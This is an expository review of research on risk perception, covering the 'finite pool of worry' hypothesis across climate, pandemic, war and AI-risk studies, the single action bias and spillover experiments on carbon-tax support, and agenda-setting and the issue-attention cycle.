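The psychologist Elke Weber took that step in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) reported the first direct test in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*. Fourteen farmers from the Argentine Pampas planned the crops for an imaginary farm and rated how worried they were about four risks, from 0 ("not at all worried") to 10 ("extremely worried"). They then received a forecast of La Niña conditions, which in that region mean a very dry spring, and repeated the exercise with the rest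 of the scenario unchanged.

| Average worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The political situation | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of seed, fertilizer and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| All four added together | 28.9 | 31.3 |

After the forecast, farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although Argentina's politics had not changed. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it.

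This evidence is weak. The half-point fall in political worry was significant only at the 10% level, and with 14 people a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about -0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level. No comparison group answered twice without seeing a forecast, so political worry may have dropped because the farmers were answering for the second time. Worry about input prices also rose twice as much as worry about the climate, which was the biggest change in the table and not one that a fixed pool of worry would predict.

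The findings about the farmers became well known through Weber (2006), an article on why global warming doesn't frighten people more. Weber's summary gives the results for climate and politics but leaves out the number of farmers and their increased worry about input prices. It adds an example from the United States, where fear of terrorism after the September 11 attacks seemed to reduce concern about the environment and civil liberties. Weber warned people who wanted to make global warming more frightening that, if they succeeded, the public might worry less about other things that deserved concern. She advised them to consider which set of risks they wanted people to keep in mind.

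### What a limit on worry would imply

"People have only so much worry" can mean several things, and a result that refutes one of them may leave another standing.

In the strong version, each person's total worry is fixed. Write w₁ for how much someone worries about the first threat, w₂ for the second, and so on up to n threats. Then

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = W

where W doesn't change. If worry about a pandemic goes up by three points, all the other worries together must go down by exactly three.

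The weak version predicts only that when one worry rises, others tend to fall by an unspecified amount, so total worry can still grow.

The attention version concerns shares. If a₁ is the share of a person's attention that goes to the first threat, then

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

When a new threat takes up some of the time people spend on threats, the old ones get a smaller share of it by definition. Displacement becomes an empirical claim when it means that the total time can't grow to make room for the new threat, so people spend less time on the old ones.

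The strong version, in which total worry is fixed, is hard to test. If one worry rose by three points and 15 others fell equally to offset it, each would fall by only 0.2 points, which most surveys would miss. Correlations between worries would also be weak when there are many of them. If n worries vary equally and always add up to the same total, the average correlation between any two is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.33 for four worries but only −0.07 for sixteen. A study of climate change alone therefore can't rule out a fixed total, and researchers need to add up as many worries as they can.

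Where survey results can be added up, they are evidence against a fixed total of worry. The farmers' four worries rose by a combined 2.4 points, though some worry that nobody asked about may have fallen. Gallup's list covers 16 domestic issues, so an offsetting fall is less likely to have gone unmeasured. After Joe Biden left office, Democrats' average worry across the whole list rose sharply and Republicans' fell sharply. If each person had a fixed amount of worry, both averages should have stayed fairly steady.

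A fall in rank is not evidence for any of these claims about worry. Someone might rate their worry about climate change at 7 and everything else lower, then rate their worry about a new pandemic at 9. Climate change would drop to second place even if their worry about it stayed at 7 or rose to 8. A pollster who asks only for the most important problem would see the same fall whether worry was limited, unlimited or contagious. Weber's example of terrorism after 2001 has this weakness unless someone measured worry about the environment separately.

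Fear of one threat could plausibly make people more fearful of others, which is the opposite of what a finite pool would produce. This *affect generalization* hypothesis goes back to experiments by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky in 1983. Researchers need to follow the same people over time to tell the two hypotheses apart, because some people are more anxious than others about everything. In a single survey, anxious people will report high worry about both the pandemic and the climate, even if each of them worries less about the climate than a year earlier.

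### Recessions and climate change

The recession that began in late 2007 made the finite pool of worry hypothesis popular among people who study climate opinion. Between 2006 and 2009, the share of Americans who considered climate change a very serious issue fell from 47% to 35%, according to Pew figures cited in *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023).

*Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011), by the economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen, linked the decline to unemployment. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less often for "global warming" and more often for "unemployment". In national surveys, people in states with rising unemployment were also less likely to think global warming was happening. An earlier version of the paper reported that in California counties where unemployment had risen, fewer residents chose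 the environment as the most important policy issue.

Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, examined more than 30 years of polls and reached a similar conclusion, attributing most of the decline in concern to economic insecurity rather than to a loss of trust in climate science. Benegal's later paper, *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, used individual-level data from 2006 to 2014. It found that local unemployment and perceived economic risk were both associated with more denial of human-caused climate change, among Democrats as well as Republicans. The result for Democrats matters because Republican politicians were turning against climate policy in the same years, which could explain the decline among Republican voters even if the economy had no effect.

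But the studies that compare places or years conflict with one that followed individuals. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz analyzed a panel of 1,043 Americans, using both people's reports of their finances and objective economic data. They found little evidence that worsening economic conditions changed people's climate attitudes. Ekinci and Van Lange cite their work for the possibility that shifting political cues caused the decline. A panel is the better design for this question because states with high unemployment differ from other states in many other ways.

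The 2020 downturn is also evidence against the recession explanation. Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2020* examined whether concern for the environment is a "luxury good" that people develop only once they have met their basic needs. Nearly all its measures of concern rose between 2018 and 2020, and only two fell, according to the findings as published by Climate Advocacy Lab. Government payments protected many household incomes in 2020, so the comparison with 2008 is imperfect, but an effect that didn't appear in such a sharp downturn can't be very reliable.

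Even if recessions do reduce climate concern, a finite pool of worry may not be the reason. The American studies mostly measured attention, through searches, and belief, rather than worry. The psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh's research in Britain likewise found the recession's effect in doubts about whether climate change was real or severe. A person who had run out of worry could set a danger aside and still believe in it. Deciding that the danger is exaggerated looks more like a way to avoid an expensive problem when money is short.

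### What happened to climate worry during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a better test of the finite pool of worry than any recession. Worry about the virus rose from nothing to very high within weeks, in most countries at once, for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed a panel of UK residents in April 2019 and surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Four questions asked how serious climate change was. Answers to three didn't change significantly, while the average for the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Another five questions asked whether climate change was real and caused by humans. Answers to four of these showed tiny but statistically significant shifts toward more belief.

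The respondents also compared the two threats directly. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19, even though they were in the fourth month of a lockdown.

These results refute the idea that a new emergency makes people dismiss climate change, as Whitmarsh had found in the recession. They are weaker evidence about worry, because respondents were asked about seriousness and belief. Evensen and colleagues recommended that later studies use more emotional measures, and suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the earlier studies. That may be so, but if any worry that survives a crisis counts as permanent, the finite-pool hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

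Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) measured worry itself in a Norwegian panel, and their results fit the hypothesis a little better. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* used data from 7,998 people to compare January 2020, before anyone had detected the virus in Norway, with the following months up to January 2021. Worry about climate change fell slightly. But if the pandemic had drained a limited pool, the people most worried about infection should have lost the most worry about the climate, and the fall didn't follow that pattern. Something else about 2020 may have caused it, such as the disappearance of school strikes from the streets.

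In several other European countries, worry about climate change seems to have increased instead, according to two large surveys analyzed in *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024).

### Fewer tweets, as much worry

Attention to climate change, however, fell on Twitter. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

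The fall was too large to be explained by pandemic tweets displacing all other subjects in equal proportion. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5% of the total in those months, which would have lowered the climate share only from 0.145% to 0.143%. Even if the pandemic in all its aspects had taken up a fifth of British tweets, the climate share would still have been about 0.116%. So people dropped climate change much faster than they dropped other subjects. Part of the reason may be that the protests and strikes that had produced many of the climate tweets in 2019 stopped when lockdown began.

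A longer study of Twitter, by Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, covered 2019 to 2021. People posted fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, both from day to day and from year to year. The absolute number of these tweets fell, even though more people were using Twitter daily and there were large wildfires and many Atlantic hurricanes to post about. This matters for the attention version of the hypothesis, which would be a truism if it predicted only a fall in their share, since extra tweets about COVID-19 would reduce that share anyway. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) count the study as support for limited worry.

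Smirnov and Hsieh also examined the emotions in the tweets. As COVID-19 cases rose, climate tweets became less negative and contained less fear and anger, which they interpreted as a decline in worry. But the change could also reflect who was still tweeting about climate change. If the angriest activists switched to the pandemic while scientists and companies kept tweeting about climate change, the average climate tweet would become calmer without any individual worrying less.

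*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) is the study that best separates attention from worry. During the pandemic, participants in the United States, Italy and China reported how much attention they paid to several threats, including climate change, terrorism and economic problems, and separately how much they worried about them. The study also used counts of tweets and news stories. As attention to and worry about COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about it did not. The result held in a large American sample followed over time.

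Worry about the pandemic and worry about climate change were positively related. One possible explanation is that people saw the two as connected, so that alarm about one was partly alarm about the other. Sisco and colleagues tested this and found that it didn't fully account for the relation. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Their study is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, and it was co-written by Weber, who had done the most to spread the idea.

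### An experiment with frightening news

The researchers in these studies could not expose some people to the pandemic and not others. In May 2021, Ekinci and Van Lange instead varied whether people were reminded of it. They recruited people in the UK through Prolific, an online research platform, and analyzed data from 402 of them. About half read a text on the threats from COVID-19, and the rest read about the history of doors. The participants then reported their anxiety, and the researchers measured their environmental behavior, their intentions to act, and which social issues they wanted to read about. A second experiment measured willingness to help refugees.

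Reading about COVID-19 made people more anxious, as intended, but did not change their behavior or intentions toward the environment or refugees. Exploratory analysis suggested that people who felt closer to the pandemic might do more for both causes, which would fit affect generalization, but that comparison wasn't randomized.

The experiment cleanly tests a slightly different question, because it measured what people did and planned rather than how much they worried about the climate. Worry could shift without changing behavior. The sample was large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, but the treatment was weak. By May 2021 people in Britain had been reading about COVID-19 for more than a year, and one more article could hardly have taken up much of their emotional capacity.

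### War and rising prices

If one threat can displace worry about another, living through an invasion should do so. In September and October 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in the parts of Ukraine under government control. Błaszczyk and Dyczek compared how much the war had changed people's lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, with how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

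Just over half of the respondents rated the war's impact on their life at 10, meaning that their life had changed completely. Among them, 56% were highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those who rated the impact at 5 or below. After adjusting for age, sex, region and type of settlement, the odds of high rather than low climate worry were 2.35 times as great in the hardest-hit group as in the least affected one.

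This is the opposite of what a finite pool would produce, but it doesn't establish that war makes people worry about the climate. Błaszczyk and Dyczek had no data from before the invasion. The middle group, with ratings from 6 to 9, was no more worried than the least affected group (40% were highly worried). Błaszczyk and Dyczek interpret this as a threshold effect, in which only severe experiences increase worry. Another explanation is that some people choose the end of any scale in a telephone survey, and would therefore answer 10 for the war and "very worried" for the weather. Some respondents may also have been thinking of environmental damage from the war itself, such as the destruction of the Kakhovka dam a few months earlier.

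Studies of people farther from the fighting have produced conflicting results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe survey experiments by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with messages about climate alone. They also describe a German experiment by Rinscheid and Koos in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce willingness to support climate action. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of research on young people, cites work that found less climate worry during armed conflicts and calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed. Lower support for climate policies doesn't necessarily mean less worry, though, because someone who wants this year's budget to go to air defense may be just as afraid of warming as before.

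The inflation that followed the pandemic provides a rougher test of whether one worry displaces another. Prices in the United States rose faster in 2022 than at any time in 40 years, and far more people named economic problems in answer to Gallup's open question. Yet the share of Americans who worried a great deal about climate change stayed about the same as it had been since 2017, including during the pandemic. Some people's worry could have fallen while other people's rose, but the stable average makes a large general effect unlikely.

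### AI catastrophe and AI's present harms

People who work on the risks of AI disagree on the same question. Some researchers and campaigners argue that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts the public from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination by biased systems or the spread of false information. This "distraction hypothesis" applies the finite pool idea to two kinds of danger from AI.

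The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about one threat displaces worry about another in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. All then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

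The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants still worried much more about the immediate harms. This is stronger evidence than most of the climate studies provide, because the headlines were assigned at random and the samples were large. Concern about immediate harms also started high, so it had plenty of room to fall.

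The experiments don't show whether stories about catastrophe displace other stories. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines and then asked everyone about both kinds of risk, so nobody had to find time for one at the expense of the other. A newspaper editor with one slot for an AI story has to choose, as does a legislative committee with time for one hearing. Critics who fear distraction could therefore accept every result of the experiments and still be right about newspapers and legislatures.

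### Why limited attention matters for priority

Surveys about worry have a similar effect, because a question about climate change reminds respondents of it. Someone who was looking after children and a sick parent in April 2020 may not have thought about global warming for weeks, but could still have truthfully told an interviewer that it worried them.

Much of the disagreement over the finite pool depends on what counts as worry. Worry about the climate probably fell in 2020 if worry means time spent in anxious thought, which is a form of attention. But the concern that people hold and will report when asked barely changed. Most surveys measure this concern, which is why they keep finding so little displacement.

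The most-important-problem question includes no such reminder, so the answers depend much more on what has recently had people's attention. This would explain how Americans' worry about climate change could stay high and steady for a decade while almost nobody named it as the most important problem. People can stop naming a risk without worrying about it any less, and by the same reasoning a campaign can make them more worried about a risk without making them more likely to name it.

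Contrary to Weber's warning, fear of one danger has mostly not reduced fear of others, so worry about AI catastrophe doesn't seem to reduce worry about bias or the climate. But these concerns do compete for front-page coverage and public conversation, and an emergency can draw that attention away from them within weeks.

Attention also doesn't automatically return to an earlier issue when the emergency ends. When the coronavirus dropped down Gallup's list in 2021, climate change did not take its place, though Americans were roughly as worried about the climate as before. Limited attention explains why a new threat has to displace some other issue, but not which one, or why climate change gained so little when the coronavirus dropped.

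## The single action bias: does one step reduce the wish for more?

The *single action bias* is the hypothesis that people who take one step against a risk feel relieved and neglect further useful steps. Much of the evidence for it, as for the finite pool of worry, comes from Elke Weber's research on farmers. If the hypothesis is right, someone who has fitted efficient light bulbs may want politicians to do less about climate change than their worry would suggest.

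Several experiments have found that thinking about small measures makes people less willing to support large ones. The effect is usually small, though, and relief from worry is probably not the main cause.

### Farmers in Illinois and Argentina

In the late 1980s Weber, then at the University of Illinois, joined agricultural economists in studying whether local farmers were thinking about climate change. *Perception and expectation of climate change* (Weber, 1998; later authors usually date the chapter to 1997) reported the results. Some farmers responded by changing production, for instance by irrigating. Others protected their income, for instance by fixing crop prices in advance on the futures market, and others wanted the government to step in. Weber later wrote that concerned farmers "hardly ever" did more than one of these things, although a combination might have protected them better.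 On this account, a farmer who had responded to the worry by irrigating was unlikely to lobby for a government program as well.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Weber surveyed 48 farmers, and about half of them didn't believe in global warming, which leaves around 24 with a reason to respond to it. Many farmers would also stop at one response without any bias. If a third of them adopted each of the three responses, independently of the other two, 30% would do nothing, 44% exactly one thing and 26% more than one. Among 24 farmers, that last group would be about six people, which is more than "hardly ever" suggests, but not by much.

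Hansen and colleagues looked for the same bias among 14 farmers in the Argentine Pampas and did not find it in a crop-planning exercise. Before and after receiving a forecast of a dry spring, the farmers rated how much attention they would give to four kinds of decision, such as which crops to plant and how to price them. Attention to pricing rose from 7.8 to 8.4 on an 11-point scale, and attention to the other three hardly changed. Farmers who expected to do more of one thing did not expect to do less of another. Hansen and colleagues suggest that planning several actions at once on paper doesn't relieve worry the way carrying one out does. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it only after the results had contradicted the prediction.

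They did report signs of the bias in the farmers' actual practices. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have bought crop insurance (−0.47).

These correlations are weak evidence. Only 8% of the farmers irrigated, and no more than 27 people answered any of the questionnaires, so the first correlation depends on about two farmers. If both happened to have no grain storage, the correlation would be near −0.5. The second correlation is harder to explain. In the same report, 74% of farmers had storage and 83% used insurance, and two yes-or-no answers that common can't have a correlation below about −0.27. The −0.47 presumably comes from a differently worded question or a different group of farmers.

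### From alarm to relief

In Weber's explanation, a person notices a danger and feels fear, which signals that something must be done. The person then takes one action, which varies from person to person and is not necessarily the most effective. Having acted, they feel less vulnerable, even if the danger has barely changed, so the fear no longer motivates them to do anything else. Weber thinks this may have served people well in evolutionary history, when a single action was usually enough to deal with an important risk.

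To test this, researchers would have to assign the first action at random, measure worry before and after it, and see whether people skipped a second step that would have helped. The farm studies recorded which practices farmers used together, but didn't establish which came first or whether anyone felt relieved. A farmer who has just paid for irrigation may have no money left for insurance, or may have less reason to insure against drought because the fields no longer depend on rain.

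Weber also cites radiologists, who often stop searching an x-ray once they have found one lesion and so miss others. But a radiologist reading a stranger's x-ray probably doesn't stop because finding a lesion eased a fear, so people can stop after one step for quite different reasons.

One of these is *moral licensing*, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to a later lapse, as when someone goes to the gym and then orders dessert. It works through self-image instead of fear, so a good deed unrelated to the danger could have the same effect. A person may also rationally judge that a problem is being handled and that their effort is better spent elsewhere. That person should want more action after learning that the first step did little. The single action bias, by contrast, predicts that people will stop even when they could easily see that the step was inadequate.

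These differences matter a good deal for political demand. If people worry less because a danger has shrunk, their response is sensible and needs no correction.

### Saving electricity in Japan

Seth Werfel, then a political science graduate student at Stanford, ran the best-known experiment on whether action at home reduces demand for government action. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a campaign called *setsuden* ("power saving") urged people to use less air conditioning and unplug their appliances. About four years later, Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people. He gave only half of them a checklist to mark the energy-saving steps they had taken, then asked everyone about a higher tax on carbon emissions.

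People who had filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, whatever their political ideology, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). They also rated energy and the environment as a lower national priority, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. The second finding is valuable here because few experiments on this subject measure priority.

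Werfel randomized the checklist, however, so people in both halves of the sample had presumably saved about the same amount of electricity. The experiment therefore measured the effect of being reminded of what one has done, just before a question about a tax, rather than the effect of saving electricity. It did not measure how often people make such a mental list before they vote.

The results also fit the single action bias poorly. When Werfel used a checklist with only one very easy action, support for the tax did not fall by a statistically significant amount, although the bias implies that one step should be enough. In a follow-up with about 200 people who had not seen the checklist the first time, those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. Werfel couldn't randomize how many boxes people ticked, so those who ticked more may have differed in other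 ways. Werfel thinks people felt they had done enough and that the government shouldn't make them do more. A test of whether people opposed government action because they felt morally good about themselves was inconclusive.

Even people who ticked a box to say recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Agreeing that recycling matters isn't an action against climate change, and it can hardly have made anyone safer.

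### A painless measure beside a painful one

Werfel's respondents were thinking about their own efforts. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked whether a small government measure could reduce support for a large one, which is closer to what happens in politics. Their small measure was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them. Electricity companies would automatically enroll customers in renewable energy but let them opt out. The large measure was a carbon tax of $40 per ton.

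Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In some of the six experiments, half could adopt only the tax, while the other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both measures and only their order varied.

| Experiment | Support for the tax when offered alone or first | Support for the tax when offered with the nudge or after it |
|---|---|---|
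| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 800 online participants, tax described neutrally | 72% | 63% |
| Same experiment, costs of the tax stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 802 online participants, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Same experiment, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 online participants, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school, order varied | 76% | 59% |
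| 757 online participants, order varied | 70% | 60% |

Some differences were not statistically significant on their own, including both in the experiment with 800 people. Pooling the environmental results gave an effect of *d* = 0.30, where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Some of the 1,208 participants and some of the policy graduates judged retirement policies, and among them a default savings plan similarly reduced support for a larger Social Security program. So the effect isn't limited to climate change, and it also occurs among people trained in policy.

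Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein checked whether people were simply reluctant to do two things about one problem, as the single action bias might suggest. If so, considering the tax first should have reduced support for the nudge, but about 86% supported the nudge whatever the order. This is good but not decisive evidence against that explanation, because people have little reason to refuse a measure that costs almost nothing, even when they already have the tax.

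People seem to have seen the nudge as a cheap substitute for the tax. On average, they wrongly rated it at least as effective as the tax at reducing emissions. In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Of these participants, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the nudge first without this information. Support was similar, at 73%, among people told that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes. Neither piece of information significantly reduced support for the nudge.

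Such a brief correction would probably not have worked if people had stopped caring about the problem. They still wanted effective action but were wrong about what would be effective. Some may have wanted to believe the painless option would work because it spared them the tax, as Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suspect.

These choices were all hypothetical and made within minutes of reading about the policies. No one had campaigned for either measure, and no opponent pointed out that the nudge was weak.

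### How often small steps reduce support

Outside experiments, people who do more for the environment in their own lives are also more likely to support climate policy. The single action bias could still exist, because concerned people tend to do both, but any reduction in support has to be weighed against this strong tendency in the opposite direction. Psychologists call the effect of one behavior on another *spillover*, which is positive when the first behavior encourages the second and negative when it discourages it.

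Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, examined when spillover turns negative, a result that resembles Weber's own hypothesis. The first of their two experiments analyzed data from 3,182 Americans. Some ticked off their sustainable habits on a list of 13, some did this and then wrote about how the habits related to their values, and some did neither. All of them then considered a carbon tax in their state. Half read a description that stressed the cost to the average consumer, about $60 a month, and half read one that stressed what polluting industries would pay.

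The checklist alone reduced support for the carbon tax on individuals by *d* = 0.16, about half the size of the pooled effect in the nudge experiments. It had no significant effect on support for the tax on industry, and it did not reduce support for the tax on individuals when people also wrote about their values. Describing the tax as one on industry rather than individuals, without the checklist, increased support by *d* = 0.98. Who seems to be paying therefore matters far more for winning a vote on a carbon tax than whether voters have been recycling.

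Sparkman and colleagues also found that people who had filled in the checklist agreed more strongly that higher carbon costs were unfair to them because they already did a lot. This sense of unfairness statistically accounted for the drop in support, and people can have it without feeling any safer. The checklist did not change the belief, held by more than 85% of participants, that addressing climate change requires both lifestyle changes and policy.

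A second experiment, with 1,599 people, used only the tax on individuals. Support was 50% without a checklist and 45% with one, but the difference was not significant. When people also explained how their habits related to their values, their identity and their views on how others should behave, support rose to 57%. Across both experiments, the checklist alone reduced support by *d* = 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect is probably real, but small enough that a well-run study could miss it.

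Other experiments with reminders have had mixed results. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) studied 1,846 New Zealanders who owned small rural properties. Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Landcare Research reported that this lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture. But in three American surveys in 2021 and 2022, summarized by the Institute for Public Relations, reminders did not reduce people's willingness to take collective action on climate change. They had no effect on support for a carbon tax paid by individuals and increased support for one paid by companies.

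The American surveys are especially hard to reconcile with the single action bias, because the reminders made people feel more strongly that they had already done enough. On Weber's account, that feeling should have weakened their wish for more action. The reminders also strengthened people's sense of themselves as environmentalists, which may have offset that effect.

Only a few small experiments have had people take a new action, which is harder than reminding them of past ones. *From plastic bottle recycling to policy support* (2016) had some of 283 American students recycle a water bottle and others throw one in the trash. It found evidence that recycling reduced support for a campus environmental fund among Democrats. Lacasse (2017) asked a random subset of 125 people to adopt a new green habit of their choice for three weeks. They became more likely to contact their senator about climate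 change, but the habit had little direct effect on their support for policies to cut emissions or on how important they considered climate issues politically.

Contacting a senator is political demand in the strict sense, so Lacasse's finding is stronger evidence than another survey answer about a tax. But an experiment with about 60 people in each group can reliably detect only medium or large effects, and a single positive result among several outcomes may be due to chance.

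A 2019 meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues found that positive spillover was more likely when researchers measured intentions than when they measured behavior, whether observed or self-reported. Saying yes to a carbon tax in a survey takes no more effort than stating an intention, so the rise to 57% in Sparkman and colleagues' second experiment may overstate how many extra votes such reflection would produce.

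### Can a first law satisfy the public?

The single action bias could also apply to whole countries. After a government holds a summit or passes a first law, the public could relax and stop pressing for anything stronger. None of the studies above tested this with a real law, so it remains conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from the nudge experiments, in which one government measure reduced support for a stronger one.

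Weber's mechanism doesn't easily apply to voters who hear about a new law. In theory, her farmers felt better because they had acted themselves, but these voters have done nothing. Hearing that someone else has acted may also bring relief, but neither the farm studies nor the checklist experiments tested this.

A law also differs from a checklist because it can reduce the danger. In Wlezien's terms, it can make the problem smaller, so fewer people should name it even if the issue matters to them as much as ever. A fall in demand for further action would show a bias only if it were larger than the law's actual effect justified.

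Real events rarely allow that comparison. As vaccination spread in 2021, fewer Americans named COVID-19 as a top problem, but vaccines made the virus less dangerous, so much of the decline was probably reasonable. British concern about the environment peaked in the month of the Glasgow climate summit and later gave way to concern about prices. The summit may have satisfied people, but rising energy bills or the end of the news coverage could also explain the decline.

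An experiment could separate a reasonable response from a bias. Researchers would tell some people that their legislature had just passed a law against a danger, describing it as strong to half of them and weak to the rest. They would then invite everyone, including people who hadn't been told about a law, to write to their representative. If both laws reduced the number of letters equally, that would support the single action bias. If only the strong law reduced it, people would be judging how much remained to be done. The last experiment by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suggests that people do make this judgment, since support for the tax was higher when they knew how little the nudge would achieve.

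Voters often don't find out how much a law will do, because its sponsors have an incentive to present it as the solution and few people read the text. A weak first law on climate change or AI could therefore reduce demand for further action if the public overestimated its effect, even if no one felt the relief that Weber described. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting household actions as steps toward limiting climate change. Campaigners could describe a first law in the same way, though whether that would keep up pressure on a government is untested.

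## News coverage, party leaders and distance: other reasons a risk stays low

People can attend to only a few dangers at once, but that limit doesn't explain why climate change is so seldom one of them. The relief people feel after taking a first step against a danger is too weak an effect to explain it either. Researchers have also studied what editors choose to cover, what party leaders say, how far away a danger feels, and what people believe about their neighbors' opinions. The evidence for these explanations is very uneven, and much of it is about worry or support for policies rather than how much priority people give the risk.

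### What the news covers

*Agenda-setting* is the idea that news coverage influences which issues people consider important, even when it doesn't change their opinions on those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, and compared the answers with the coverage each issue was getting. The issues ranked in nearly the same order by voters' answers as by news coverage. McCombs and Shaw argued that people learn about most national problems only through the news, and take frequent, prominent stories as a sign that a problem matters.

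A match like this across a handful of issues can't show whether editors influenced voters or the reverse, since both may have been reacting to the candidates. But the pattern has held over longer periods, with a correlation of 0.78 between news magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question across the 1960s. Experiments also support a causal effect. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed volunteers edited versions of the evening television news for several days, and those who saw extra stories about a problem, such as weak military defenses, came to consider it more important.

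Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed scores of such studies and called the evidence mixed but mostly favorable. They found the link strongest for issues that don't directly affect most people, such as foreign policy. Shoppers notice inflation without reading a newspaper, but few people would know about a new virus abroad or a dangerous AI system unless someone reported it.

This puts slow risks at a disadvantage, because they depend heavily on coverage yet produce few of the events that reporters cover. The planet warms by a few hundredths of a degree a year, so editors wait for a summit, a scientific report or a flood before running a story on it. COVID-19, by contrast, gave them new case counts to report every morning.

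Even a problem that does get into the news tends to drop out again. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this the *issue-attention cycle* and divided it into five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse at this stage than when the public finally noticed.
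2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People are also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars create smog, for example, but drivers value being able to get around.
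4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs that governments set up during the excitement mostly survive.

Downs thought problems were most likely to follow this path if they hurt a minority much more than everyone else, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and were not exciting or had stopped being so. Climate change fits the second condition best, because nearly everyone uses fossil fuels. It fits the first less well now that almost half of Americans say they have felt its effects.

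Peters and Hogwood (1985) pointed out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs relied on impressions instead of measurements. They tested his idea on government activity by recording 2,071 times that the US created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The environment had the sharpest peak, with 67% of its changes falling in the 1970s. In five areas with earlier peaks, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that a problem never returns fully to obscurity.

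The 66% is probably too high. Peters and Hogwood's "1930s" covered less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve, so the later periods had more time for changes to happen. The number of agencies is also a poor measure of the public's interest, although activity tended to peak during or just after peaks in public concern.

Polls on pollution in the 1970s are a better test of what happens to opinion as attention fades. Resources for the Future reviewed a decade of surveys and found that pollution largely disappeared from Americans' answers about the country's biggest problems after 1970, but support for protecting the environment held up. Downs was therefore right that attention would fade, but this did not reflect a loss of support.

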